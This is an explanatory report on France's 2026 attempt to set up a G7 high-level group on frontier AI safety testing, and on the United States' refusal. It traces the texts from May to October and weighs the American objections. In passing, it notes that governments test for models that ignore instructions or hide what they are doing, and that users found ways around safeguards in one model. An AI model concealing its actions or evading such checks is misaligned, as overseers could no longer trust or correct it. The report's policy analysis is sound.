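# France's planned December 2026 return to G7 talks on frontier AI safety testing

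## What France promised, and how the G7 takes decisions

France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, asked the other members that autumn to help it set up a high-level group on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The G7 is an informal group of seven large industrial democracies (France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada), and the European Union also takes part. Members of the new group would have assessed the models and told each other about risks and incidents. The United States refused. On 4 November Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, told the French Senate that the attempt had failed and proposed reopening the talks in December. As of 6 December 2026 there was no public sign that they had resumed. France chairs the G7 until 31 December, and the United States takes over the next day.

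Le Hénanff had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to win a commitment to the group, according to *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026), a Greek news report based on a Politico story. She told the senators that Washington was not ready to issue a joint statement with the other six and had asked them to wait for the results of its own evaluation. The report gives her words in Greek translation, so the exact wording is not very reliable. But "joint statement" fits what else is public about October, and the term is central to the dispute.

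Her post is junior. The French Economy Ministry's press kit, *Présidence française du G7* (2026), lists her as minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, which places her under the economy minister, Roland Lescure. According to the short guide *Présidence française du G7* (2026) from AFNU, the French United Nations association, she also leads the G7's digital work during France's presidency. She still held the digital portfolio in early November, when Κουνέλη wrote.

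### Frontier models, testing and incidents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2026 the term covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The American company Anthropic had released them on 9 June, and they were its most powerful models up to then, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). In the text that France issued after the October meeting, the term is shorthand for both frontier models and frontier systems, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), which relies on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

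Pre-release testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer makes it available. Dangerous abilities include helping someone attack computer networks or develop chemical or biological weapons. Among dangerous behaviours, governments worry most about unintended ones that could lead to people losing control of the system. Testers also try to bypass a model's safeguards. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government had learned of ways to bypass some of its safeguards, including one meant to stop users from searching for software flaws. Anthropic called the weakness minor.

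An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to doing so. Unlike a risk, which may never materialise, an incident has already happened and can be investigated. Laws define the term differently, so two governments that agree to share reports of incidents may mean different events.

### How the G7 works

The G7 began in 1975, after the first oil crisis, as a meeting of leaders. It has no founding treaty and, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. It also has no formal powers, so a government that breaks a G7 promise faces little more than embarrassment.

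The G7 has no staff of its own, so it depends on the country that holds the presidency. The Banque de France's *C’est quoi le G7* (2026) explains that one of the seven members takes the presidency each year, supplies the resources for the group's work and sets its main directions. The presidency can decide what the members discuss and when they meet, but it cannot make them agree.

Below the leaders' summit, most of the work happens in parallel tracks, each with its own ministers and officials. France chose seven for 2026: finance, trade, foreign affairs, development, home affairs, digital and environment. AFNU notes that some presidencies have run as many as twenty. Around sixty working groups of senior officials do the detailed preparation. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, prepare the summit itself. They had held their third meeting, in Toulouse, by the start of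 June, according to the Élysée's *G7 Évian 2026*.

AI safety doesn't fit neatly into one track. In a footnote to the October text, France listed four existing G7 channels that deal with some part of it:

- the digital and technology working group;
- a cybersecurity working group of national cyber agencies;
- a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, in the finance track;
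- the Ise-Shima cyber group, in the foreign affairs track.

These channels can move at different speeds. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI at the Évian summit in June. It also reported that they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials rehearse a crisis on paper. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) gave no date for them. The finance track had a shared plan a few days before the digital ministers met on 20 October and failed to agree on one.

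### From a draft to a working body

The G7 has no rulebook for creating a new body, but it usually follows a path that can take a new subject to a working group within a single presidency. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders treated quantum technology as a major strategic priority for the first time, according to *G7 France*, a volume on the Évian summit. They agreed on a "common vision" and a G7 group on quantum technologies to carry it forward.

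A G7 decision starts with a draft from the presidency, though other governments can have the idea first. CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September 2026 that he had talked to his counterparts about an AI safety organisation. But France controlled the G7 agenda that year, so a Canadian plan needed French help to get onto it.

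Officials from each member then negotiate the wording. A government that dislikes a sentence can ask the others to drop or soften it, and a careful reader can often see where this happened. In the University of Toronto's copy of the digital ministers' declaration, which the G7 (2026) issued in Paris on 29 May, the passage on energy still has two stray closing square brackets. These are probably left over from the negotiation, since diplomats put brackets around words that someone has yet to accept. The ministers also wrote "we will initiate discussions" on AI risk assessment, which commits all of them, but "the French Presidency will initiate discussions" on a scientific initiative about children online, which commits only France.

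Next, ministers or leaders approve the text without a vote. It goes out as a joint text only if every member accepts it, so one refusal is enough to stop a new body from being created. The French proposal failed at this stage.

If the ministers approve the new body, it needs a mandate that sets out its members, its tasks and whom it reports to. G7 members can settle this in the joint text or leave it to officials afterwards, but questions about the mandate can also affect approval. A White House official complained that the French group had no clearly defined remit. The presidency normally calls the first meeting. The body also has to survive the next change of chair, as the quantum group did when the digital ministers welcomed the continuation of its work under France in May 2026. A high-level group created in December 2026 would pass to an American presidency within weeks, and an unwilling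 chair could let it lapse by not convening it. The American position therefore matters both because the United States must consent as a member and because it will be the 2027 chair.

If one member says no, the others can still do quite a lot, provided they don't call it a G7 decision. The presidency can keep inviting ministers back. AFNU's April calendar showed no digital ministers' meeting after 29 May, but Le Hénanff held two more, so the lack of a published December date is weak evidence that there won't be a meeting then. December is also not too late in the year for a result, since the G7 (2025) digital ministers issued a joint declaration in Montréal on 9 December under the Canadian presidency.

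Governments can also work in smaller groups. Le Hénanff told the senators that the Europeans would carry on among themselves. French and Japanese officials met in Tokyo on 5 November, the day after her hearing, to discuss AI security, mobile networks, quantum technology and the protection of young people online. 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026) reports that this was the 24th round of a regular dialogue, so it was hardly a response to the American refusal, but the two countries can use it without anyone else's permission. A few days later France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration by governments and companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, though the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak.

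The other six G7 governments could agree on how to test a model and still lack access to it. Some of the most capable models are American, and in June the US government demanded that Anthropic keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreigners. The company then shut off access to both for a time.

### Joint declaration and chair's statement

All G7 members approve a joint declaration, while a chair's statement is a summary that the presidency issues on its own authority. Neither is legally binding, but the other members can hold the United States politically to a joint declaration because it approved the text. With a chair's statement, they can only quote France's account of the meeting.

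The digital track produced one of each in 2026. The May text opens with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records it as the adopted outcome of a meeting that the United States attended. The British government published it as the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), a text "agreed at the G7". Washington therefore almost certainly accepted the promise to start talks on making AI risk assessments easier to compare.

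The text of 20 October is a chair's statement, and its wording is much more guarded. According to 春夏冬, it says that the French presidency alone "recognised" that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are global, while the members as a whole "were able to consider" several ways to strengthen coordination, including a dedicated high-level group. A government can consider an option and then reject it, so the statement is true even though the United States said no. The October text is therefore not evidence that the G7 backed the group.

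A chair's text does not always mean that negotiations failed. The Italian institute IAI notes that leaders at the Kananaskis summit reached consensus on two technology documents, one on AI and one on quantum, while a separate Chair's Summary recorded their commitment to secure and trustworthy AI adoption. In October 2026, however, the chair's summary took the place of an agreed text on AI security.

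The United States was still signing other G7 texts. The leaders' AI statement at Évian was joint, and the French Foreign Ministry's *France's 2026 G7 Presidency* (2026) lists a joint declaration by the foreign ministers from their meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November, less than a week after Le Hénanff's hearing. This suggests the United States objected to this particular proposal, which is somewhat better for France than a general breakdown because a different proposal might be accepted.

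It is also hard to call the refusal a breach of the May declaration, because the ministers had promised discussions, which took place, and not a new body.

### Timeline, May to December 2026

- 29 May: G7 digital ministers in Paris issue a joint declaration and promise talks on AI risk assessment.
- 17 June: G7 leaders at Évian issue a joint statement on advanced AI.
- September: Le Hénanff holds a first ministerial meeting to seek a high-level group.
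- 22 September: Canada's AI minister says he has discussed an AI safety organisation with his counterparts.
- 16 October: Japan's finance minister announces planned G7 exercises on AI risks.
- 20 October: Digital ministers meet online, and France issues a chair's statement.
- 4 November: Le Hénanff tells the French Senate that the United States has refused; she proposes new talks in December.
- 9 November: Governments and companies sign the Paris Call.
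- 10 November: G7 foreign ministers end their Paris meeting with a joint declaration.
- 6 December: No public sign that the talks have resumed.
- 31 December: The French presidency ends.

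## What France proposed between May and October 2026

In May, the G7 digital ministers promised only to compare their methods of judging AI risk. The high-level group first appeared in an official text in October, as one option among several. France does not seem to have published a draft mandate for the group, so the best evidence of what France wanted is the wording of the 2026 texts and what ministers said at the time.

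### Paris, 29 May: comparing ways to judge risk

In Paris, the digital ministers made secure AI the first of their four priorities, ahead of AI adoption by small firms, the resilience and resource use of the digital sector, and children's safety online. Their joint declaration describes the dangers of faults in AI systems, such as design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and of malicious misuse, such as attacking computer networks or developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The ministers wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to both.

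They promised one concrete step, a round of talks under the French presidency with the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's policy analysis, and the Network links government AI testing bodies. The talks were meant to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". A risk assessment framework is a method for deciding which dangers to look for in a model, what evidence counts and how bad a result must be before someone acts. If two frameworks are comparable, a British official can read a Canadian assessment and know roughly what its "high risk" means.

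That is useful but modest, because governments can compare frameworks without testing any models or sharing results. This probably helps explain why all the members, including the United States, could accept the sentence.

The May text omits several things that France wanted by the autumn. The ministers wrote about "advanced AI" but never used the word "frontier", and they didn't mention incidents or people losing control of a system. They also avoided the phrase "AI safety", although the British government's page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* uses it as a label for the first topic. The declaration itself uses "secure", "responsible" and "trustworthy" for AI, and "safety" mostly for children online. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026) also has children in its headline, and describes the AI part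 as guarding against misuse and vulnerabilities.

### Évian, 15 to 17 June: the leaders turn to frontier models

The leaders met at Évian only days after the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from foreigners, and frontier AI moved up the agenda. Founders and chief executives of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined a working session with G7 leaders for the first time, according to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto. They discussed access to frontier models and cooperation against threats such as cyberterrorism. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries or companies a way around the US restrictions.

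The leaders' written agreement was narrower. The passage on frontier AI is probably part of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported. This was a consensus text. According to the G7 Research Group's transcript, President Emmanuel Macron said at his closing press conference that the G7 leaders had adopted nine statements unanimously.

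A statement about economic growth is an odd place for AI safety, but it fits the economic questions that the leaders gave to finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts. The leaders did not ask any of these groups to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they did not include digital ministers. The G7 Research Group judged that the substance of Évian's digital commitments made up for their smaller share of the total than at earlier summits. That seems generous on dangerous models, because the leaders promised closer coordination without creating anything to carry it out.

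Still, because of the promise, France could present a coordinating group as a way to carry out what the leaders had already accepted in general terms. Japan's communications ministry described the October videoconference as a follow-up to both the Paris meeting and the Évian summit, 春夏冬 reported.

### September: talks without a text

The September meeting is the least documented of the four. Le Hénanff told the French Senate only that she had held a meeting that month. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken with his G7 counterparts that day, according to The Canadian Press. The two ministers were very probably describing the same talks, though neither account confirms it.

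These talks were also less formal than the other meetings. 日本時事新聞 counts only two meetings of G7 digital ministers under the French presidency, on 29 May and 20 October. No declaration or chair's statement from September seems to exist, and the ministers announced no agreement.

Solomon's remarks show how far the discussion had moved since May. He had raised the idea of an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had supported such a body the week before, and Solomon had also discussed AI safety with G20 countries on 18 September. The Canadian Press linked this activity to several weeks of public alarm about AI.

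So by late September, at least two G7 governments wanted a new body. It isn't clear whether the ministers discussed the French and Canadian ideas as one plan or two. France was asking for a group inside the G7, while Carney's model was the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system and has members well beyond the G7.

### 20 October: the chair's statement

Le Hénanff hosted the October videoconference. All seven G7 countries took part, along with the EU and the OECD. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined as guests, but only for the second agenda item, protecting children online. France kept the discussion of frontier models within the G7 and the OECD.

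France then issued its chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models, which 春夏冬 describes in detail from the provisional Japanese translation. English translations of the Japanese are reliable enough to show what the statement covers, but not to support conclusions that depend heavily on a single verb.

Much of the statement repeats the May declaration. The opening sentence on AI's benefits, which lists productivity gains, better public services and advances in science and medicine, is almost identical. So is the warning about malicious use for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Diplomats often reuse agreed language because governments find it harder to object to words they have already accepted.

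The main addition in October was unintended model behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, which France placed next to cybersecurity problems as a risk arising from the models themselves. In May the ministers had named design flaws. Misuse tests check whether a model can help someone who wants to do harm, but testing for loss of control requires finding out what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, including whether it ignores instructions or hides what it is doing.

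#### Measures before and after release

According to the statement, the ministers and other representatives discussed "appropriate measures" that a model's provider could take to identify, assess and reduce risks. The measures would apply at every stage of development, which France said meant both before and while the model is deployed and on the market. For example, a provider might test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards before release, and afterwards watch for misuse and fix safeguards that users have learned to bypass.

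Those are examples of what such measures usually involve. The statement, as 春夏冬 describes it, specifies no particular test and no level of risk at which a company should hold a model back. It also describes the work only as something providers could do. France added that the discussion had revealed several approaches on which the members' jurisdictions were converging, but apparently did not list them.

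The statement is firmer on information. France wrote that G7 members needed a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding and identifying the risks and incidents connected with frontier models, and to sharing information about them. It also stressed the "unique role" the G7 could play as a place for like-minded countries to coordinate. The statement comes closest to arguing for a new arrangement here, but this passage is only France's own summary.

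#### The existing work France wanted to use

France did not propose to build a testing organisation from nothing. It wanted to draw on the members' national bodies and on four kinds of international work:

- the International Network, for methods of testing and measurement;
- technical standards from ISO and IEC, which work worldwide, and from the European bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC;
- the OECD's working party on AI governance;
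- the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative from 2023 under which developers voluntarily publish accounts of how they manage risk.

Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily, which limits the whole plan because the G7 could not compel a company to share a model or a test result. None of these four is an obvious place for one government to warn another, in confidence and at short notice, about a particular model. Standards take a long time to write, and the Hiroshima reports are public documents in which companies describe themselves.

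### Four channels and the gap between them

The statement introduces the high-level group here as one option for building on the four existing G7 channels in the footnote. The group would make it easier for the relevant tracks to coordinate, including when a serious, fast-moving event involving frontier models fell under more than one track.

The **digital and technology working group** belongs to the track that produced the May declaration. This is the track that deals with AI policy as such, including the Hiroshima process and the promised talks on risk assessment frameworks. France doesn't describe the group's membership in its footnote.

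In 2026 the national agencies in the **cybersecurity working group** worked on AI, telecoms, small firms and post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). The digital ministers noted in May that the results had informed their own discussions of AI. The working group also adopted a declaration, which the European Commission welcomed, according to CADE's *European Commission welcomes G7 declaration on AI and cybersecurity risks*. The declaration covers attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model.

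The finance track works through the **Cyber Expert Group**. In a statement published by HM Treasury (2025), the group encouraged governments to monitor AI developments, work with companies and academics, and address new cybersecurity risks early.

The finance track as a whole moved faster than the digital one. On 19 May, ten days before the digital ministers met, finance ministers and central bank governors agreed in Paris to strengthen information sharing because of frontier models such as Mythos, according to Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, in Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of the G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). By July she expected the G7 to discuss standards for AI security and defence. She was concerned that if an advanced model found many flaws in banks' systems at once, the banks would have to decide which to fix first (Adnkronos, *Japan's Katayama Says G7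 to Discuss AI Defense Standards*, 2026).

The **Ise-Shima Cyber Group**, named after the Japanese venue of the 2016 summit, belongs to the foreign affairs track. Diplomats would have to be involved if, for example, one state used an AI model to attack another.

If a government laboratory found that a new model could break into a widely used type of software, cyber agencies would need to warn the owners of the affected systems, and bank supervisors would need to know which banks depend on the software. The digital ministry might be the only office that regularly talks to the model's developer. Diplomats would need the same facts if a hostile government were already using the flaw. Each of these officials has a G7 group, but the groups sit in separate tracks, and nobody is responsible for making sure a warning in one reaches the others. 春夏冬 also reads the footnote as a sign that responsibility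 for AI security is scattered and needs a link across the tracks.

France could reasonably have asked the leaders' sherpas to pass on warnings instead, since they already work across all the tracks. But sherpas are generalists who spend much of their time preparing summits. In June the leaders could take up the restrictions on Anthropic's models almost at once because they were already about to meet. If a similar event had happened in November, they would have had no imminent summit at which to discuss it.

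The group would also have largely left out chemical, biological and radiological misuse, and loss of control. Three of the four channels are cyber groups, and perhaps only the digital working group would be an obvious place to deal with these risks. A body that only connected the four would have been well placed to handle an AI-assisted attack on banks, but much less so a model that gave dangerous help with a pathogen. For the pathogen case, France would have had to bring in health or weapons experts from outside the footnote's list.

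### Two descriptions of the group

On 4 November, Le Hénanff described a more ambitious role for the group to the Senate's economic affairs committee. Κουνέλη reported her as saying that members would assess the most advanced models and exchange information on risks and incidents. Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026) reports that the minister also defended a French "third way" in AI at the hearing and rejected dependence on American and Chinese models.

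| Task | Chair's statement, 20 October | Le Hénanff's account, 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the G7 tracks | The stated purpose of the group | Not reported |
| Coordinate when something serious happens quickly | Part of that purpose | Not reported |
| Share information on risks and incidents | Something G7 members need to do, with no body assigned | A task of the group |
| Assess frontier models | Something providers can do, with national bodies' work to draw on | A task of the group |

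Both descriptions include assessment and information sharing, but only Le Hénanff gave these tasks to the group. France may have asked for the larger version and then written a more cautious text in October, when it had to summarise a meeting at which one member disagreed. Or Le Hénanff may have simplified a coordination plan for senators who had many other things to ask about. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because she also told the senators that she had spent two meetings seeking a commitment, and members hardly need two ministerial meetings to agree on better contact between working groups. The evidence is thin, though, and a Greek report of a French hearing may have lost some detail.

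The two versions can also be combined. National testing bodies could examine the models and pass their findings to senior officials, who would decide which other governments and which tracks needed to know. "High-level" suggests senior officials, since ministers and directors do not run technical tests. But this design is a guess, and France has not described it in any public text.

Some basic questions had no public answer by early December:

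- **Membership.** France did not say whether ministers, sherpas or heads of testing bodies would attend, or whether the OECD would have a seat.
- **Budget.** Someone would have had to lend officials and pay for any testing. No figure or host appeared.
- **Access to models.** Members might have tested models themselves, or only read what developers and the US government chose to show them.
- **Powers.** Nothing indicates whether the group could have recommended a delay to a release, or only discussed one.

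To handle crises, members would also have needed to know which events counted as serious, who could call an urgent meeting and how widely they could share a secret warning. France may have left these points open on purpose, since governments sometimes find it easier to agree to a body first and argue about its work later. Leaving them open also allowed Washington to object that the group had no clear remit.

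A new G7 body can be small. In May the same ministers welcomed the continued work of "point of contact groups" on semiconductors and digital standards. The October wording leaves open whether France meant a similar group, with named officials who agree to contact each other, or a standing committee with access to test results.

### Where the other members stood

Le Hénanff complained that Washington would not join a statement with the other six, which implies that the six were ready to make one. This is the French account, however. In public, the other governments spoke mostly about cooperation on AI security in general and offered little direct support for the group itself.

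Japan's position is the best documented. Its communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii (藤井比早之), told the October meeting that it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier models, according to 春夏冬. He offered Japan's cooperation with the other members and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing, the two tasks in Le Hénanff's account. But the ministry's summary does not record him endorsing a high-level group, and he put more emphasis on keeping the Hiroshima process able to respond quickly to new risks.

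Japan launched that process, so it has an interest in where the work goes. 春夏冬 argues that Japan benefits if the G7 builds on existing frameworks, because it can contribute one it already runs, whereas members would compete over the design and leadership of a new institution. He adds that Japan would need to decide which ministries represent it in a group that covers digital, financial and diplomatic work. Other members would presumably face the same problem. 日本時事新聞 reported that when French officials presented the G7's results in Tokyo on 5 November, the two sides explained their own policies and announced no new agreement or joint project.

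Canada was the most openly ambitious of the six, but it was pushing its own idea. Solomon's board would have evaluated models before release, which goes further than anything in the October statement. Canada was also building ties outside the G7. On 13 October, a week before the videoconference, Solomon was in London to renew a partnership with Britain on AI security, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). In November, Canada joined the Paris Call, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out.

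The British government welcomed the May agreement and renewed its partnership with Canada, so it clearly wanted to work with other countries on the subject. It does not appear to have said publicly whether it wanted this group.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was conciliatory at Évian. She told technology executives at the lunch that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best AI models, and she praised American steps to make companies act responsibly when they introduce powerful new ones, techpartner.news reported. She spoke four months before the October statement, so her remarks reflect Europe's wish for access more than the French plan. The Commission also welcomed the cyber agencies' declaration, which shows that it supported G7 work on AI security, at least in that narrower form.

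Germany and Italy seem to have taken no public position on the group. German officials discussed AI with Japan in Berlin on 8 September, and the G7 ministers credited Italy's 2024 presidency with advancing the Hiroshima reporting framework, but neither fact is much evidence of their views on a new body. Both governments may have supported France in private. They may also have had doubts about cost or overlap that they did not have to raise once the United States refused.

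## Why the United States refused

The White House said it refused the French group because the group had no clearly defined remit and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. Both are fair criticisms of France's written proposal, but they probably don't explain the whole refusal. On 1 September, seven weeks before the group appeared in an official text, a White House official said Washington would press G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). A clearer remit might therefore not have been enough to win US support.

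### Two accounts of the refusal

Le Hénanff described the refusal on 4 November in a Senate hearing that was mostly about other subjects, including, according to Public Sénat, European preference in public purchasing, the environmental footprint of data centres and cyberattacks. Molierac (2026), in *Souveraineté et emplois*, presented it as a hearing on the government's AI strategy. Le Hénanff said, according to Κουνέλη, that the attempt had failed because the United States preferred its own approach. She described this as Washington's position at this stage, pending its own evaluation, which left some room for a change of mind.

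The unnamed White House official who responded was much blunter and apparently said nothing about waiting. Besides making the two objections, the official pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy AI models safely. The official does not seem to have disputed that frontier models can be dangerous or that someone should test them.

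The two accounts are compatible, since diplomats often ask for more time when they would rather not say no. But if Washington only wanted to finish an evaluation, the other six could return to the proposal once that was done. If it objected to any new body, a later meeting would not help unless France changed the proposal. The statement of 1 September makes it more likely that Washington objected to any new body.

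### The American alternative

#### The voluntary testing framework

In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models. Under it, a company can give government officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so officially a company can refuse access and still release its model.

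Companies may find it hard in practice to decline a government review. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model. He said the process was voluntary but added, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. By then the government had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing.

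Axios reported that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The public therefore can't check which models qualify, which tests officials run or what happens after a bad result. G7 governments may know more through private channels.

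The technical work would most naturally fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, CAISI has instructions to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. So the United States had some means of testing models when it turned France down.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

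The Force takes its name from Trump's effort to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He began the effort in his speech to the UN General Assembly in late September, and on 29 September he issued an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that, under the order, the executive branch was to use the new term. Trump announced the Force on 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

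The Super Intelligence Force is a four-person team that coordinates the US government's AI work, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

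According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, a list that does not include foreign governments.

Nothing suggests that the Force tests models itself. Its members can decide who does the testing and what the government does with the results, but they would need CAISI or the intelligence agencies to do the technical work. As of 6 December, the Force did not appear to have published any assessment of a model or plan for working with allies.

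Like the group France wanted, the Force is small, high-level and meant to connect offices that each deal with part of the problem, but it does this inside one government. It could tell the Treasury and the intelligence agencies about a dangerous model, but Japan or Germany would still depend on someone in Washington deciding to call them. The two bodies could also have worked together, with someone from the Force as the American member of the G7 group. Bessent, as Treasury secretary, already deals with his G7 counterparts in the finance track.

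### What the American evaluation could be

No US official has publicly said which evaluation the other six were supposed to wait for. It was most likely a review of American policy, probably one involving the Force. The Force was 16 days old when the digital ministers met on 20 October, and a new team would want to settle its own policy before signing an international text. The White House official also mentioned the Force in responding to the French complaint.

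At the start of September, Curi reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy while it was still divided at home. American officials may also have had no agreed position to take into the G7 talks.

Le Hénanff may instead have meant the tests of individual models under the voluntary framework. The word "evaluation" fits these tests well, perhaps better than it fits a policy review. But the government would have to repeat them for each new model, so there is no obvious point when the results would be complete. The framework is also secret, so it would be odd to ask six governments to wait for its results unless Washington intended to share them privately.

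Alternatively, the Americans may have just been evaluating the French proposal. If so, the White House reply was the result of that evaluation, and there was nothing more to wait for.

A policy review seems somewhat more likely than the other two readings combined, but this judgment rests on one word that has been translated at least once. None of the readings has a known deadline. This matters a lot for France because Washington could let the French presidency end without formally rejecting a revised proposal.

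### Was the remit unclear?

An American official could not have known from the October statement, as 春夏冬 describes it, or from Le Hénanff's more ambitious account whether joining meant naming a contact person or letting six other governments examine OpenAI's next model.

Canada's parallel idea for a technology stability board probably added to the confusion. A French-language headline on a Quebec news site on 22 September, *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme*, said the G7 was working to set up a body responsible for AI safety. Such a body sounds much more like an oversight agency than a contact group does.

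Still, vagueness is a better reason to negotiate than to refuse. The United States could have offered a short mandate that limited the group to sharing warnings and ruled out joint testing. It could also have blocked any later expansion, and it would have chaired the group from January. There is no public sign that it proposed such a mandate, which suggests it did not want the group in any form, at least not yet.

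A government that doubts the value of an international body still has some reason to stop it before its first meeting, even if it could control what happens afterwards. Such bodies are easier to create than to close, and a chair that lets one lapse attracts criticism.

The administration's complaint about clarity is also a little awkward, because it keeps its own testing framework secret. However, France was asking for a commitment, while Washington was not asking anyone to join its framework.

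### Did existing bodies already do the work?

The bureaucracy objection holds only to the extent that the French group overlapped with what already existed. The overlap was large for testing but small for coordination.

| Task | What already existed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test American models before release | The US voluntary framework and CAISI | A public arrangement for giving allies the results |
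| Improve testing methods | The International Network | Little that a high-level group could add |
| Share information on risks and incidents | Separate G7 channels, mostly for cybersecurity | A clear route for biological risks or loss of control |
| Coordinate across G7 tracks in an emergency | The Force, within the US government only | An equivalent among the seven governments |

The International Network best supports the American argument. The German Marshall Fund notes that the United States has stayed in it alongside eight other countries and the EU, and that its purpose is to strengthen the science behind AI evaluation. If France wanted the G7 to develop its own tests, the G7 would have duplicated work that Washington already supported. However, the network's scientists compare measurement methods, and they are not the right people to decide at short notice whether six finance ministries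 need to know about a flaw in banking software.

Governments could also keep talking without a new body. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Axios in early September that the EU was working on a framework for pre-deployment testing and for trusted-partner access to models. She said the EU was still discussing the subject with its G7 partners. This somewhat supports the American case, because the existing talks already covered the most contentious part of the French plan.

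The White House objection about bureaucracy is reasonable against a standing committee with its own testers, which would have needed money, security clearances and probably a host institution. It is weak against a contact group, which would have consisted of a few officials who already had other jobs.

### The French answer and the wider argument

France does not seem to have directly answered the charge about the remit, and Le Hénanff only expressed regret at the outcome. The October statement already contained France's best reply to the charge of duplication, a proposal to build on existing bodies and standards. France had no comparable reply to the other charge because it had not published a remit.

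French diplomats were also pressing the subject outside the G7. On 30 October, Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) covered the French foreign minister's reflections on what he presented as an unprecedented episode on AI at the UN Security Council. France evidently saw AI safety as a matter for governments to handle together, but Washington answered in November that it preferred to work with its own industry.

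Independent comment on this refusal is scarce, but the broader American position had already drawn criticism. On 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the positions of other leaders, even China's Xi Jinping. The criticism is now slightly out of date, because Trump announced the Force nine days later and at least some of its work concerns safe deployment. The claim that the United States is isolated is harder to dispute, since Le Hénanff described the October split as one against six.

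The June restrictions on Anthropic's models give the critics a stronger argument. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that the restrictions were significant because they did not distinguish between adversaries and allies. A G7 group could not have overruled them, but it would have given allied governments a place to ask what the danger was and whether their own systems were exposed.

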